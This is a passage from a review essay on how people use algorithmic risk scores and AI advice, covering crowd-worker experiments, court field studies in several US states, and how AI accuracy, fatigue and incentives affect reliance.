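Lin and colleagues conclude that algorithms can outperform people "in ecologically valid settings". This describes the task fairly, because rare outcomes and missing feedback are both common in criminal justice. But the participants were crowd workers, and the information was only partly realistic because the researchers made sure that all of it was consistent and relevant to risk. They acknowledge that real files are messier. They also cite earlier studies in which algorithms outperformed judges and correctional officers, which are better evidence about professionals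 than their own experiment.

### Showing people the score

Participants in these two experiments did not see the tool's score, so the experiments measured how well people predict without advice, not how they rely on it. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) measured reliance in an experiment on pretrial release, the decision whether to hold an arrested person in jail until trial. They asked 554 Mechanical Turk workers to estimate the chance that a defendant, if released, would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. Each judged 25 defendants, and some also saw estimates from a model the researchers had built to resemble the tools courts use.

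The experiments used only defendants whom courts had released, because nobody knows what the others would have done if released. Judges also have to assess the excluded defendants, who may be harder cases.

The researchers scored each estimate with a version of the Brier score:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant breaks the terms of release and 0 if not. A prediction of 20 percent for someone who complies scores 1 − 0.2², or 0.96. Participants averaged 0.756 without the model and 0.786 with it, while the model alone scored 0.807. As in many other experiments on AI advice, participants would have done better on average by copying the model's predictions.

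Green and Chen measured the model's influence with a version of the weight of advice that compares people who saw its estimate with people who didn't. Its influence averaged 0.61. But when the model's estimate was higher than people's own, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants (p = 0.02). Green and Chen call such differences "disparate interactions". A court could adopt a tool with acceptable statistical properties and still get biased results because of how people respond to it.

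### When feedback made predictions worse

The same researchers then varied how people received the score. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, also published in 2019, randomly assigned 1,156 people predicting pretrial outcomes and 732 predicting loan defaults to six versions of the task. Average Brier scores for four of the versions, and for the model alone, were:

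| Version | Pretrial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Model's estimate displayed | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own answer first, then the model's estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model's estimate displayed, then feedback on the outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

In the other two versions, participants saw an explanation of the model's estimate or found the estimate already filled in as their answer. Neither version produced significantly different results from showing the estimate alone.

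Having people answer before they saw the model's estimate for each case gave the best results in both settings, though the gain over displaying the estimate was small. It also produced the smallest racial disparities in how people responded to the model. Their first answers were already better than those of people who never saw the model. They seem to have learned from the model's estimates on earlier cases, as the apartment buyers did, unlike the Catalan participants who did worse when they expected advice.

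The feedback result seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, who found that feedback helped. Green and Chen noticed that after the first case, participants began making many more extreme predictions, including 0 percent. The feedback showed only whether the person had broken the terms, and many participants responded by treating their predictions as yes/no answers.

This habit affects the two measures of performance very differently. Suppose each defendant in a group has a 30 percent chance of breaking the terms. Someone who predicts 30 percent for all of them earns an average Brier score of 0.79 (higher is better here), and someone who predicts 0 percent earns 0.70. If the researcher converts the predictions to yes or no, both people predict "no" every time and are right 70 percent of the time. People can therefore learn from feedback how rare an outcome is and improve their yes/no accuracy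 while their probability estimates get worse. The experiments also differed in other ways, notably in whether participants saw a model's estimate, so the choice of measure may not be the whole explanation.

Green and Chen also report that participants generally did not rely more on the model when its predictions were more accurate. This apparent failure of appropriate reliance may have been unavoidable, because participants who had only the same few facts as the model had little chance of knowing in advance which estimates would turn out badly. A 20 percent estimate of the risk of rearrest can be reasonable and still earn a low score if the defendant is later rearrested. In the low-carbohydrate experiment, by contrast, participants could spot the AI's mistake by looking carefully at the photograph. Rates of over-reliance and under-reliance in the rearrest task are therefore hard to compare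 with those from tasks where people can check the answer.

### Ten seconds and a moving threshold

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, examined several of these design choices in one experiment. They gave 531 Mechanical Turk workers descriptions of 40 offenders from Pennsylvania and asked how likely each offender was to have been rearrested within three years, and whether they thought it had happened. For 25 of the offenders, participants also had a model's estimate. One group saw the estimate at once, and the other answered first, then saw it and could revise.

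People who saw the model's estimate at once gave final estimates that were an average of 16.1 percentage points from it, compared with 13.3 points for people who had answered first. Fogliato and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought people who saw the estimate at once would anchor on it, starting from the model's number and not moving far enough away. The researchers suggest that people who had already given their own opinion felt freer to accept the model's, while the others wanted to show that they weren't just copying. The two groups were about equally accurate, so this experiment did not reproduce the small benefit of answering first that Green and Chen had found.

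Participants who answered before seeing the model's estimate then moved 37 percent of the way to it on average, so they did not ignore the model. The absence of anchoring means only that showing the estimate earlier did not pull people closer to it.

According to the abstract, most assessments took under 10 seconds, but the median in the results is 10 seconds, or about 12 without the second answers, which were quicker. Participants read the description and answered both questions in that time, so many probably didn't read everything, even though the researchers had already excluded about 900 people for failing an attention check. The main results held when the researchers dropped the quickest answers. Pretrial decisions often take only a few minutes, so speed alone doesn't make the task unrealistic, but those decisions still take many times longer than 10 seconds.

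Participants also answered the two questions inconsistently. When they put the chance of rearrest at 40 to 49 percent, they predicted rearrest 44 percent of the time. Across all estimates below 50 percent, they did so 26 percent of the time. Only about a third of participants always predicted rearrest above 50 percent and no rearrest below it, and most of the others used no fixed threshold. They may have misunderstood probabilities, answered carelessly or considered it worse to miss a future offender than to wrongly predict rearrest.

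Lin and colleagues assumed a threshold of 50 percent in their experiment. When Fogliato and colleagues applied that threshold to their own data, accuracy hardly changed, but the share of people wrongly expected to be rearrested fell from 49 to 41 percent. If participants in the violent-crime task also tended to predict rearrest at estimates below 50 percent, their own yes/no answers would have included even more false alarms than the threshold produced, and their accuracy without feedback might have been lower than 60 percent.

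The form of the question also affected how much people seemed to rely on the model. Participants who moved their probabilities more than a third of the way to the model's changed their yes/no answers in only 10 percent of cases, and their agreement with the model's implied yes/no prediction rose from 62 to 65 percent. A researcher who asked only for yes/no answers might have concluded that the model hardly influenced anyone.

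Fogliato and colleagues also found no evidence of the racial differences that Green and Chen had reported. One possible reason is that they required a p-value below 0.001, a threshold that the difference in influence in Green and Chen's first experiment would not have met. Fogliato and colleagues' model also used race as an input, to avoid overestimating the risk for white offenders relative to Black ones. Two experiments found these differences and one did not, so it's unclear how much they depend on the model and cases used.

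### Predicting rearrest and deciding what to do

Even a perfect experiment on predicting rearrest would leave out most of what a judge has to consider at sentencing. Fogliato and colleagues had records of what Pennsylvania judges decided, and compared them with rearrest and with participants' predictions. For people convicted of drug offences, the results were:

| Measure | Felonies | Misdemeanours |
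|---|---|---|
| Judges imposed incarceration | 68% | 21% |
| Police rearrested the offender within three years | 47% | 45% |
| Participants predicted rearrest | 66% | 59% |

Judges incarcerated people convicted of felonies more than three times as often as people convicted of less serious offences, although the two groups were about equally likely to be rearrested. The researchers judged that any rearrests prevented by incarceration could not explain such a large gap. Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines depend mainly on the gravity of the offence and the offender's record, and judges must justify departures from them in writing. Across all offences, one extra step on the state's gravity scale was associated with 63 percent higher odds of incarceration, but only 5 percent higher odds that a participant would predict rearrest.

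Fogliato and colleagues would not be surprised if judges predicted risk much as their participants did. They argue that nobody could infer sentencing decisions from such predictions, even if judges made them. A score might persuade a judge that a man convicted of a serious felony is unlikely to reoffend, without changing the judge's view of what punishment he deserves.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested whether a score only improves a judge's estimate of risk, without changing how the judge weighs that risk against everything else. The study used 2,140 Mechanical Turk workers. Some predicted the risk that a defendant would break the terms of release, while others decided whether to release or detain the same defendant. A parallel experiment concerned government loans for home improvements,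 where the aim of helping poorer applicants competes with the risk of default. Within each group, some people saw a model's estimate and others did not.

The researchers used separate people for predictions and decisions because asking someone to estimate a risk could itself make them think more about risk. They then took the average prediction for each defendant as the risk that the decision-makers perceived. With R as this perceived risk in tens of percentage points, so that R is 3 for a risk of 30 percent, their results for pretrial release were:

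log odds of detention without the model = −2.74 + 0.60R

log odds of detention with the model = −3.88 + 0.87R

At a perceived risk of 30 percent, seeing the model's estimate lowered the chance of detention from about 28 to 22 percent. At 60 percent, it raised the chance from about 70 to 79 percent. Seeing the estimate therefore made decisions depend more heavily on perceived risk, apart from any change in how people estimated that risk. In simulations, this shift reduced detention overall but widened the gap between Black and white defendants by 1.9 percentage points.

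In the loan experiment, seeing the model's estimate lowered participants' average prediction of default risk from 38.5 to 24.3 percent, yet they still rejected about 22 or 23 percent of applications. Green and Chen conclude that the model made people more averse to risk. At a perceived risk of 30 percent, the chance of rejection rose from about 9 to 19 percent when people saw the estimate.

The experiment's weak point is that nobody asked the decision-makers how risky they thought each applicant was. They may have given the model less weight than the predictors did, especially since only the predictors earned a bonus for accuracy. Decision-makers who largely disregarded the model would keep rejecting the same applicants and would look more cautious in the analysis. The pretrial result could also arise because, without the model, individuals' views of a defendant probably vary widely around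 the average, which would make decisions look less closely tied to average risk than they are. The experiment is good evidence that better predictions need not lead to matching changes in decisions, but weaker evidence about why.

Green and Chen mention an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to incarcerate a poorer defendant and less likely to incarcerate a better-off one. Without the judges' risk estimates, it is unclear whether they gave more weight to risk or changed their minds about how risky each defendant was.

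Predicting risk is probably closer to deciding on pretrial release than to sentencing, because the chance of flight or rearrest is central to that decision. But a court considering release must also protect the defendant's liberty and avoid unnecessary harm to their family. A judge might accept that a mother of three has a 40 percent risk of missing her court date and still release her, but detain someone with the same score who is accused of a shooting. An experiment that treated those decisions as predictions would count the judge as following the tool in one case and rejecting it in the other, although the judge believed the score both times.

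## What do judges do with real risk scores?

Judges in many American courts see a risk score before they set bail or pass sentence. The scores are advice, so the judge's discretion matters, as *Judging Risk*, a study of sentencing in Virginia, points out. Evidence from the courts suggests that judges respond to the scores but often overrule them, sometimes for reasons unrelated to predicting crime.

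### Sentencing in Virginia

In July 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk assessment tool for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences whose recommended sentence was jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for facts such as age, employment and criminal record. The state set a cutoff meant to identify the 25 percent of these offenders at lowest risk. For anyone who scores below it, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommends diversion (probation, a similar alternative or a shorter jail term).

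Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants whose risk scores fell just below and just above the cutoff for recommending diversion. The two groups pose almost the same risk, so any sharp difference in their sentences probably comes from the recommendation. Defendants who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. This supports the basic laboratory finding that advice influences decisions. But judges diverted only 44 percent of the defendants recommended for diversion, and 16 percent of those who were not.

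The departures varied with defendants' age, sex, employment and race. Among defendants with the same score and guideline sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23 than older ones. They were also more lenient towards women and unemployed people. Among defendants without a recommendation for diversion, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white defendants with similar scores.

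Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises a defendant's risk score, but courts have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that introducing the risk instrument raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and that the rise would have been 15 points if judges had always followed its recommendations.

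Many of these lenient decisions would count as under-reliance if they were scored as predictions of reconviction. In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) instead interpret the departures as a sign that judges had other objectives. Their interpretation fits what Fogliato and colleagues found about sentencing in Pennsylvania.

The researchers also checked whether judges were catching the instrument's mistakes, as the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County seemed to do. They built their own measure of risk, and it did not predict which recommendations judges rejected. But it relied largely on the same kinds of records as the instrument, so it could not reflect anything a judge had learned only in the courtroom.

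Overall, the share of non-violent offenders who went to jail or prison did not change. Sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less as the years passed. The hospital radiologists, by contrast, rejected fewer alerts over time, so familiarity with a tool doesn't have one predictable effect on reliance.

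### Bail in Kentucky

A 2011 Kentucky law required risk assessment in bail decisions. It also made release without a money bond the default for defendants rated low or moderate risk, although judges could override it. If judges had always followed the default, the share of these defendants who were free before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that it rose by only four points, from 63 to 67 percent, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform.

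The median judge released 37 percent of these defendants without a money bond, but some judges released more than 70 percent that way and others almost none. Virginia's judges also varied widely, diverting between about 20 and almost 70 percent of low-risk offenders. An experiment with only a few judges could therefore produce a misleading average.

*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) reports Albright's finding that Kentucky's judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, which increased racial disparities in release. The judges' unequal responses resemble the "disparate interactions" that Green and Chen found among lay participants.

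Stevenson and Doleac attribute the increase in racial disparities in the Kentucky research largely to regional differences in how far judges adopted the tool. If judges in mostly white counties follow recommendations for leniency more often than judges in counties with more Black residents, the statewide gap will grow even when every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. A laboratory experiment can detect whether a person treats Black and white defendants differently, but it can't detect this regional effect.

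### A tool that Pennsylvania judges ignored

Pruss interviewed 23 people, including 15 judges from five counties, about a sentencing instrument that Pennsylvania introduced in 2020. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, calling it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". The state's sentencing commission also found in its initial analysis that the instrument had no impact on sentencing.

Laboratory researchers often explain such behaviour by a person's distrust of algorithms. Pruss argues that this can't be the explanation here, because even judges who strongly supported risk assessment disliked this tool. She identifies three organisational causes:

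- Counties had different habits about when to order a pre-sentence report, which gives the judge more information about a defendant. The tool's only advice was to consider getting such information.
- The commission had removed controversial features after years of criticism. An early version gave judges a detailed picture of the person's risk. The final version displayed only the words "Additional Information" for people at low or high risk, and "NA" for everyone else.
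- Information about the tool often failed to reach judges properly.

The second cause may be the most important for comparing these judges with laboratory participants. A judge who reads "Additional Information" can't tell whether the defendant is at low or high risk, so ignoring the message may be reasonable. The interviews are weak evidence about how judges would treat an informative score, but they show that a tool's output can lose most of its information before it reaches the judge. This doesn't happen in an experiment where the researcher controls what participants see.

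Only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached took part. She thinks the participants probably knew more about risk assessment than most of their colleagues, so unfamiliarity may be an even bigger obstacle among judges in general.

### The trial in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether a judge saw scores from the Public Safety Assessment. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) or to require cash bail. The assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

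In the experiment described by Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, court staff calculated the scores for every case. They gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation, and the person's age and criminal history. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family or record.

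The early results cover 1,891 people. The judge required cash bail in about 25 percent of cases with or without the printout, and Imai and colleagues concluded that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on how people behaved afterwards. They found some evidence, which they describe as only suggestive, that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for higher-risk men.

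An unchanged total can hide changes in individual decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations, which the researchers knew even when the judge did not:

| Recommendation and decision | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
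| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Recommendation cash bail, judge signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Recommendation signature bond, judge cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). The judge became stricter in some cases and more lenient in others, and the two shifts cancelled out. As with the hospital radiologists, the recommendations didn't cause most of the agreement, because the judge's decisions matched about 70 percent of them even when the judge hadn't seen them.

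Judges disagreed with the recommendations about a fifth less often when they could see them. This reduction is near the low end of what Berger and colleagues found for people who disagreed with an AI, though the estimate has a wide margin of error.

The trial may also understate the influence of the scores, because the same judge decided cases with and without the printout. The judge could have learned from the printouts how the tool treats certain kinds of record, as the apartment buyers learned a model's formula. That knowledge could then have affected decisions in the cases without a printout.

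### Measuring mistakes when some outcomes are unseen

To tell whether the advice improved decisions, researchers need to know which decisions were wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a signature bond as wrong if the person then misses court or commits a crime, and cash bail as wrong if the person would have complied on a signature bond. They can observe mistaken signature bonds but not mistaken cash bail, because nobody knows how someone given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

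Randomisation provides a way around it. Suppose researchers randomly divide 2,000 people into two equal groups, and the judge sees advice for only one of them:

| Decision and behaviour | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, broke the terms | 150 | 130 | −20 |
| Signature bond, complied | 600 | 620 | +20 |
| Cash bail, would have complied on a signature bond | Unknown | Unknown | −20 |
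| Cash bail, would have broken the terms on a signature bond | Unknown | Unknown | +20 |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would comply on a signature bond. With advice, the judge gave signature bonds to 20 more of these people, so 20 fewer must have received cash bail unnecessarily. The judge also gave signature bonds to 20 fewer people who broke the terms. The advice therefore prevented 40 mistakes, even though nobody knows how many mistakes the judge made in total in either group.

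The method assumes that the advice affects people only through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for example, the judge told people about their high scores and this made them behave differently.

Evaluating the formula's recommendations on their own is harder, because no group had its bail set by the formula alone. When the formula recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, researchers can see what the person did. When the formula recommended a signature bond and the judge chose cash bail, they can't see what the person would have done on a signature bond, but this happened in fewer than 10 percent of cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst possible results for the formula, and the range was often narrow enough to be informative.

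### Judge alone, judge with advice, and advice alone

The advice did not significantly change how often the judge made mistakes. One might have expected fewer mistakes, because participants in Green and Chen's experiments predicted pretrial outcomes better when they saw a model's estimates.

Following the recommendation in every case would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions, and to significantly more mistakes overall when the outcome was violent crime. Which did better depends on how bad unnecessary cash bail is compared with wrongly giving someone a signature bond. For violent crime, the judge alone did better if unnecessary cash bail was at least 0.35 times as bad. For missed court dates, it had to be at least 1.63 times as bad. The evidence was inconclusive at lower values, and it never favoured the recommendation alone.

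Unlike most laboratory participants, this judge would not have done better by copying the advice. But that doesn't show that the judge predicted behaviour better than the scores did. The formula recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, compared with the judge's 25 percent. Only about 5 percent of people went on to commit a recorded violent crime, so on that measure the stricter formula was almost bound to make more mistakes, even if the scores ranked people well. A more lenient cutoff might have changed the result.

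Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, an open language model, to decide each case from the same facts that the assessment used. It too imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. This result is weak evidence about newer models, or about a model that could read the police officer's account. The researchers present all their results as an illustration of the method because they used interim data.

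### The wider pattern

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk assessment in criminal courts and concluded that the assessments have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Their evidence includes a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues, which found that the odds of incarceration were 37 percent lower with risk assessment. In a court that incarcerated half of its defendants, this would lower the rate to 39 percent, a larger change than Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest when they call the reduction small. The finding still calls for caution because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

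The reviewers also found no sign that judges over-rely on the tools. But frequent overrides don't rule out over-reliance, and most court records don't reveal which recommendations were wrong. (The review also puts agreement at 70 percent when the Dane County judge had the advice, but that is the figure for cases without it.)

A study by Angelova and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, helps explain why overrides have mixed results. Some of its 62 judges did better than the algorithm, and these judges were less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances or violent charges. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict future misconduct particularly well. Judges have information that an algorithm lacks, as researchers often assume of experts, but only some seem to use it well.

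The review also covers simulations in which an algorithm replaces judges. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that this could reduce pretrial misconduct, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that such studies overestimate how often judges mispredict, because a judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old may know the risk. Judges who can overrule an algorithm also won't necessarily achieve the gains estimated in simulations.

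### Reasons to reject a score that a laboratory leaves out

Most state trial judges have to win elections or secure reappointment. Voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but they rarely notice when a judge jails someone who would have been harmless. According to Stevenson and Doleac, judges tend to give harsher sentences as re-election approaches. In many experiments, by contrast, the payment rule penalises overestimates and underestimates of risk equally.

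Political pressure can also make a score more useful to judges. Virginia has a separate instrument for sex offenders, which can only recommend raising the upper limit of a sentence, but sentences became shorter on average after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges who wanted to be lenient could defend themselves by pointing to a low score if the person reoffended, a protection that crowd workers don't need.

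The law also affects what a judge can do with a score. Wisconsin law directs judges to consider a person's ties to the community, which the Public Safety Assessment leaves out. In Virginia, judges must give written reasons for a sentence outside the guidelines, but a recommendation for diversion only widens the range of acceptable sentences, so a judge can ignore the recommendation without explaining why. By contrast, the Allegheny hotline workers had an incentive to follow the strongest recommendations, because they needed a supervisor's approval to reject them.

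Defendants can also challenge a score in court. *Assessing Risk*, an article on sentencing, describes Eric Loomis's argument that a company's secrecy about its risk tool violated his right to due process. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and courts have placed few restrictions on the tools. A judge may still prefer reasons that everyone in the courtroom can examine. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of pretrial judges, raises the concern that a score which misrepresents risk can undermine the legitimacy of the officials who use it.

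Finally, a judge rarely acts alone. In Virginia, nearly nine in ten felony convictions come from guilty pleas, and the score is available while the lawyers negotiate. A prosecutor may already have used it, or decided to ignore it, before the judge sees the agreement. In Pennsylvania, unlike in a laboratory study, following the tool's advice could make work for other people. The judge might have to ask an overworked probation department for another report, and Pruss warns that defendants might spend longer in jail while they wait for it.

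### The score and the reform around it

A defender of laboratory research could reply that field studies often can't isolate the effect of a score. Courts usually introduce one along with training, new rules and publicity. In Kentucky, the same law introduced the mandatory assessment and the new default, so we can't tell how much of the four-point rise was due to the score. Pennsylvania launched its instrument during the pandemic, after years of public criticism. New Jersey's jail population fell sharply after the state adopted risk assessment as part of a much larger bail reform.

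The objection is weaker for Virginia. Defendants on either side of the cutoff faced the same judges, rules and publicity, so the comparison isolates the effect of the recommendation. But it can't show the effect of the information in the score, because the two groups had almost the same score. The Dane County trial also holds these conditions constant, but the printout combined the scores with a recommendation and a summary of the person's record. If the printout changed a decision, any of these could have been responsible.

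Neither study shows how judges would respond under different institutions. New Jersey's governor appoints its judges, and Stevenson and Doleac note that both governors in office around the time of the reform championed it. Judges there may have had more reason to follow the scores than a Kentucky judge facing re-election.

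## Which missing conditions of real work change reliance?

Hospitals and courts differ from online experiments in many ways at once, so researchers can rarely tell from a field study which difference changed people's behaviour. For example, Gur and colleagues found that radiologists read mammograms better in the clinic than in an experiment, but their comparison couldn't show why. Researchers can learn more about causes by adding one missing condition, such as a deadline or a penalty for mistakes, to an ordinary laboratory task. Lin and colleagues did this with feedback and base rates. Other researchers have since varied several more conditions, though mostly with lay participants.

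### How often the AI is wrong

Laboratory AI systems tend to make many mistakes. The AI in the nutrition experiment was wrong on 25 percent of questions, and the one that advised students on LSAT questions was wrong on 40 percent. By contrast, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that decision aids in settings such as air traffic control are often highly reliable but not perfect.

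This difference can reverse a result. In a task with two possible answers, let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right, o the chance that a person accepts wrong advice, and u the chance that a person rejects right advice. Then:

joint accuracy = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o)

The first term covers cases where the person accepts correct AI advice, and the second covers cases where the person rejects incorrect advice.

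Suppose an experiment shows that a warning to check the AI's advice lowers o from 0.5 to 0.3 and raises u from 0.2 to 0.25. Here is what the warning does to accuracy:

| AI accuracy | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, as in the experiment | 68% | 73% |
| 80% | 74% | 74% |
| 95%, as in use | 78.5% | 74.75% |

The warning helps in the laboratory but does harm in real use, even though people respond to it the same way in every row. When the AI is right 95 percent of the time, only 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The warning leads people to reject 10 more of these, but also about 48 more of the 950 that are right. The warning could still be worth having if accepting a wrong recommendation were at least five times as bad as rejecting a right one.

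To do this calculation, a designer needs o and u separately. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that the share of all advice people follow isn't enough. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow two-thirds of its advice, their accuracy could be anywhere from 33 to 100 percent, depending on which advice they reject.

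A rise in appropriate reliance can also be misleading. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75 percent of trials. With a richer interface, people accepted more of the right advice (77.4 percent compared with 67.8) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4 percent compared with 43.8). Overall, they responded appropriately more often because most of the advice was right. But they were no better at telling good advice from bad, and accepted more advice whether it was right or wrong. At these rates, the richer interface would have lowered appropriate reliance if the AI had been right less than about 47 percent of the time.

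Real systems don't always have a higher p than laboratory ones. In the hospital, the blood-clot software described earlier was right on only 41 percent of its alerts, but on about 98 percent of the scans it didn't flag. Because p can differ this much within one system, a warning that improves accuracy on alerts might reduce it on unflagged scans.

### When rare errors change behaviour

The formula assumes that o and u stay the same when p changes, which is doubtful. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews research showing that people who monitor automated systems detect more failures when the system is less reliable. If so, o will be higher in a workplace where the AI rarely errs than in an experiment where it errs often.

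In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested a similar idea with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés. He gave some recruiters an AI's recommendations and randomly varied how good the AI was. The abstract on the Innovation Growth Lab's website reports that recruiters with the better AI judged applications less accurately than those with the worse one. Recruiters with the worse AI put in more effort and spent longer on the résumés. They were also less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically, according to Harvard's D3 institute.

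An invented example shows how a better AI can lead to worse decisions. Suppose people stay alert with an AI that is right 75 percent of the time, following 30 percent of its wrong advice (o = 0.3) and rejecting 10 percent of its right advice (u = 0.1). Their accuracy is 85 percent. With an AI that is right 85 percent of the time, they stop checking, so o rises to 0.9 and u falls to 0.05. Their accuracy falls to about 82 percent. This happens only when attention drops a lot, so not every improvement in an AI will make decisions worse. But Dell'Acqua's result is a reason to take this possibility seriously for professionals, even though those in the study used the system for only 44 résumés.

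Occasional errors might also raise u. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expect machines to be flawless. It also cites research suggesting that an aid may be worse than none if its reliability falls below about 70 to 75 percent. Several of the experiments on AI advice used systems in or below this range, so participants who ignored the advice may have been acting sensibly. But the threshold can't be the same for every task, because the students doing visual puzzles benefited greatly from an AI that was right 60 percent of the time.

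Researchers often don't tell participants how accurate the AI is, while a professional may know from training, published tests or experience. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) reports a lie-detection experiment in which only some participants knew the AI's accuracy. They improved on their own first answers by four percentage points. The other participants relied on the AI more but improved by only one point, which was not statistically significant. Withholding the AI's accuracy may therefore make people look worse at using advice than they would be at work.

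### Long runs of decisions

Participants in reliance experiments often make 20 to 50 decisions in one sitting. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people over-rely on AI in these experiments partly because they tire and stop checking. They gave 47 people 50 short biographies, each with an AI's prediction above it, and asked them to choose the subject's occupation from five options.

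The researchers put one wrong prediction in each block of five, so they could track over-reliance through the series. Some participants did all 50 biographies in one session, while others took a break of at least an hour between blocks. Some participants in each group also saw explanations of the predictions.

As the series went on, people generally spent less time on each biography, agreed with the AI more often and followed more of its mistakes. In the single session, over-reliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or about 13 points from the first block to the last. Two experiments could therefore report different levels of over-reliance just because one was longer.

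Short sessions did not clearly reduce over-reliance, as they should have if tiredness were the cause. Among people who had short sessions, over-reliance fell slightly over the series for those without explanations but rose for those with them. In one analysis, people with short sessions over-relied more on average. Zhang and colleagues found no significant differences when they compared each participant's overall rate, which is unsurprising with so few people in four conditions.

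The short sessions may also have been tiresome. Participants received a link to each one by WhatsApp, and some complained about how many there were. Another possible explanation for the rise is that people came to trust the AI as they got used to it, regardless of how the researchers spaced the tasks. The study doesn't show which explanation is right.

The cause matters for predicting what professionals will do. If tiredness is the cause, a long experiment will overstate over-reliance among dental specialists who consult an AI only occasionally, but perhaps not among radiologists, who read many scans in a row. If growing trust is the cause, even a long experiment may understate over-reliance among people who use the same system for years.

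### Pay and consequences

Researchers often offer crowd workers bonuses to make their decisions matter more to them, but seldom check whether this works. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of crowd workers making decisions with AI. Of these, 52 mentioned bonuses, and 36 stated a purpose for their incentives, usually making the experiment more realistic. Only 12 discussed how the incentives might have affected the results.

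The few studies that deliberately varied pay had mixed results. One found that rewards affected over-reliance, while another found that the amount at stake did not affect people's trust in a model. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because trust and reliance can differ and the studies used different tasks.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, put more pressure on participants by threatening them with a loss. They asked 302 people, recruited through Prolific, to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, using the same two-step procedure as Ana's experiment. Half of the advice was wrong. Each person judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules:

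- Under the basic rule, they earned $0.50 for each correct answer.
- Under the penalty rule, they also lost $0.80 for each wrong answer.
- Under the deadline rule, they earned the $0.50 only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

The penalty made people spend 40 percent longer on their first answer and 10 percent longer considering the advice. Their accuracy hardly changed, and the effect on reliance depended on whether and how the advice was explained. Without an explanation, people became less likely to stick to a correct answer when the AI disagreed. With an explanation written by ChatGPT, they also became less likely to switch when the AI was right. With highlighted words as the explanation, they switched to correct advice more often and resisted wrong advice about as well as they did without the penalty. Haduong and Smith rejected their hypothesis that the penalty would make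 reliance more appropriate.

The result supports the claim that extra effort can't replace knowledge more strongly than the claim that professionals would behave the same way with or without real patients. People usually identify fake hotel reviews only about 55 percent of the time, so thinking for longer gives them little extra information. A doctor who looks at a scan for longer may notice something, so consequences may still matter to a doctor.

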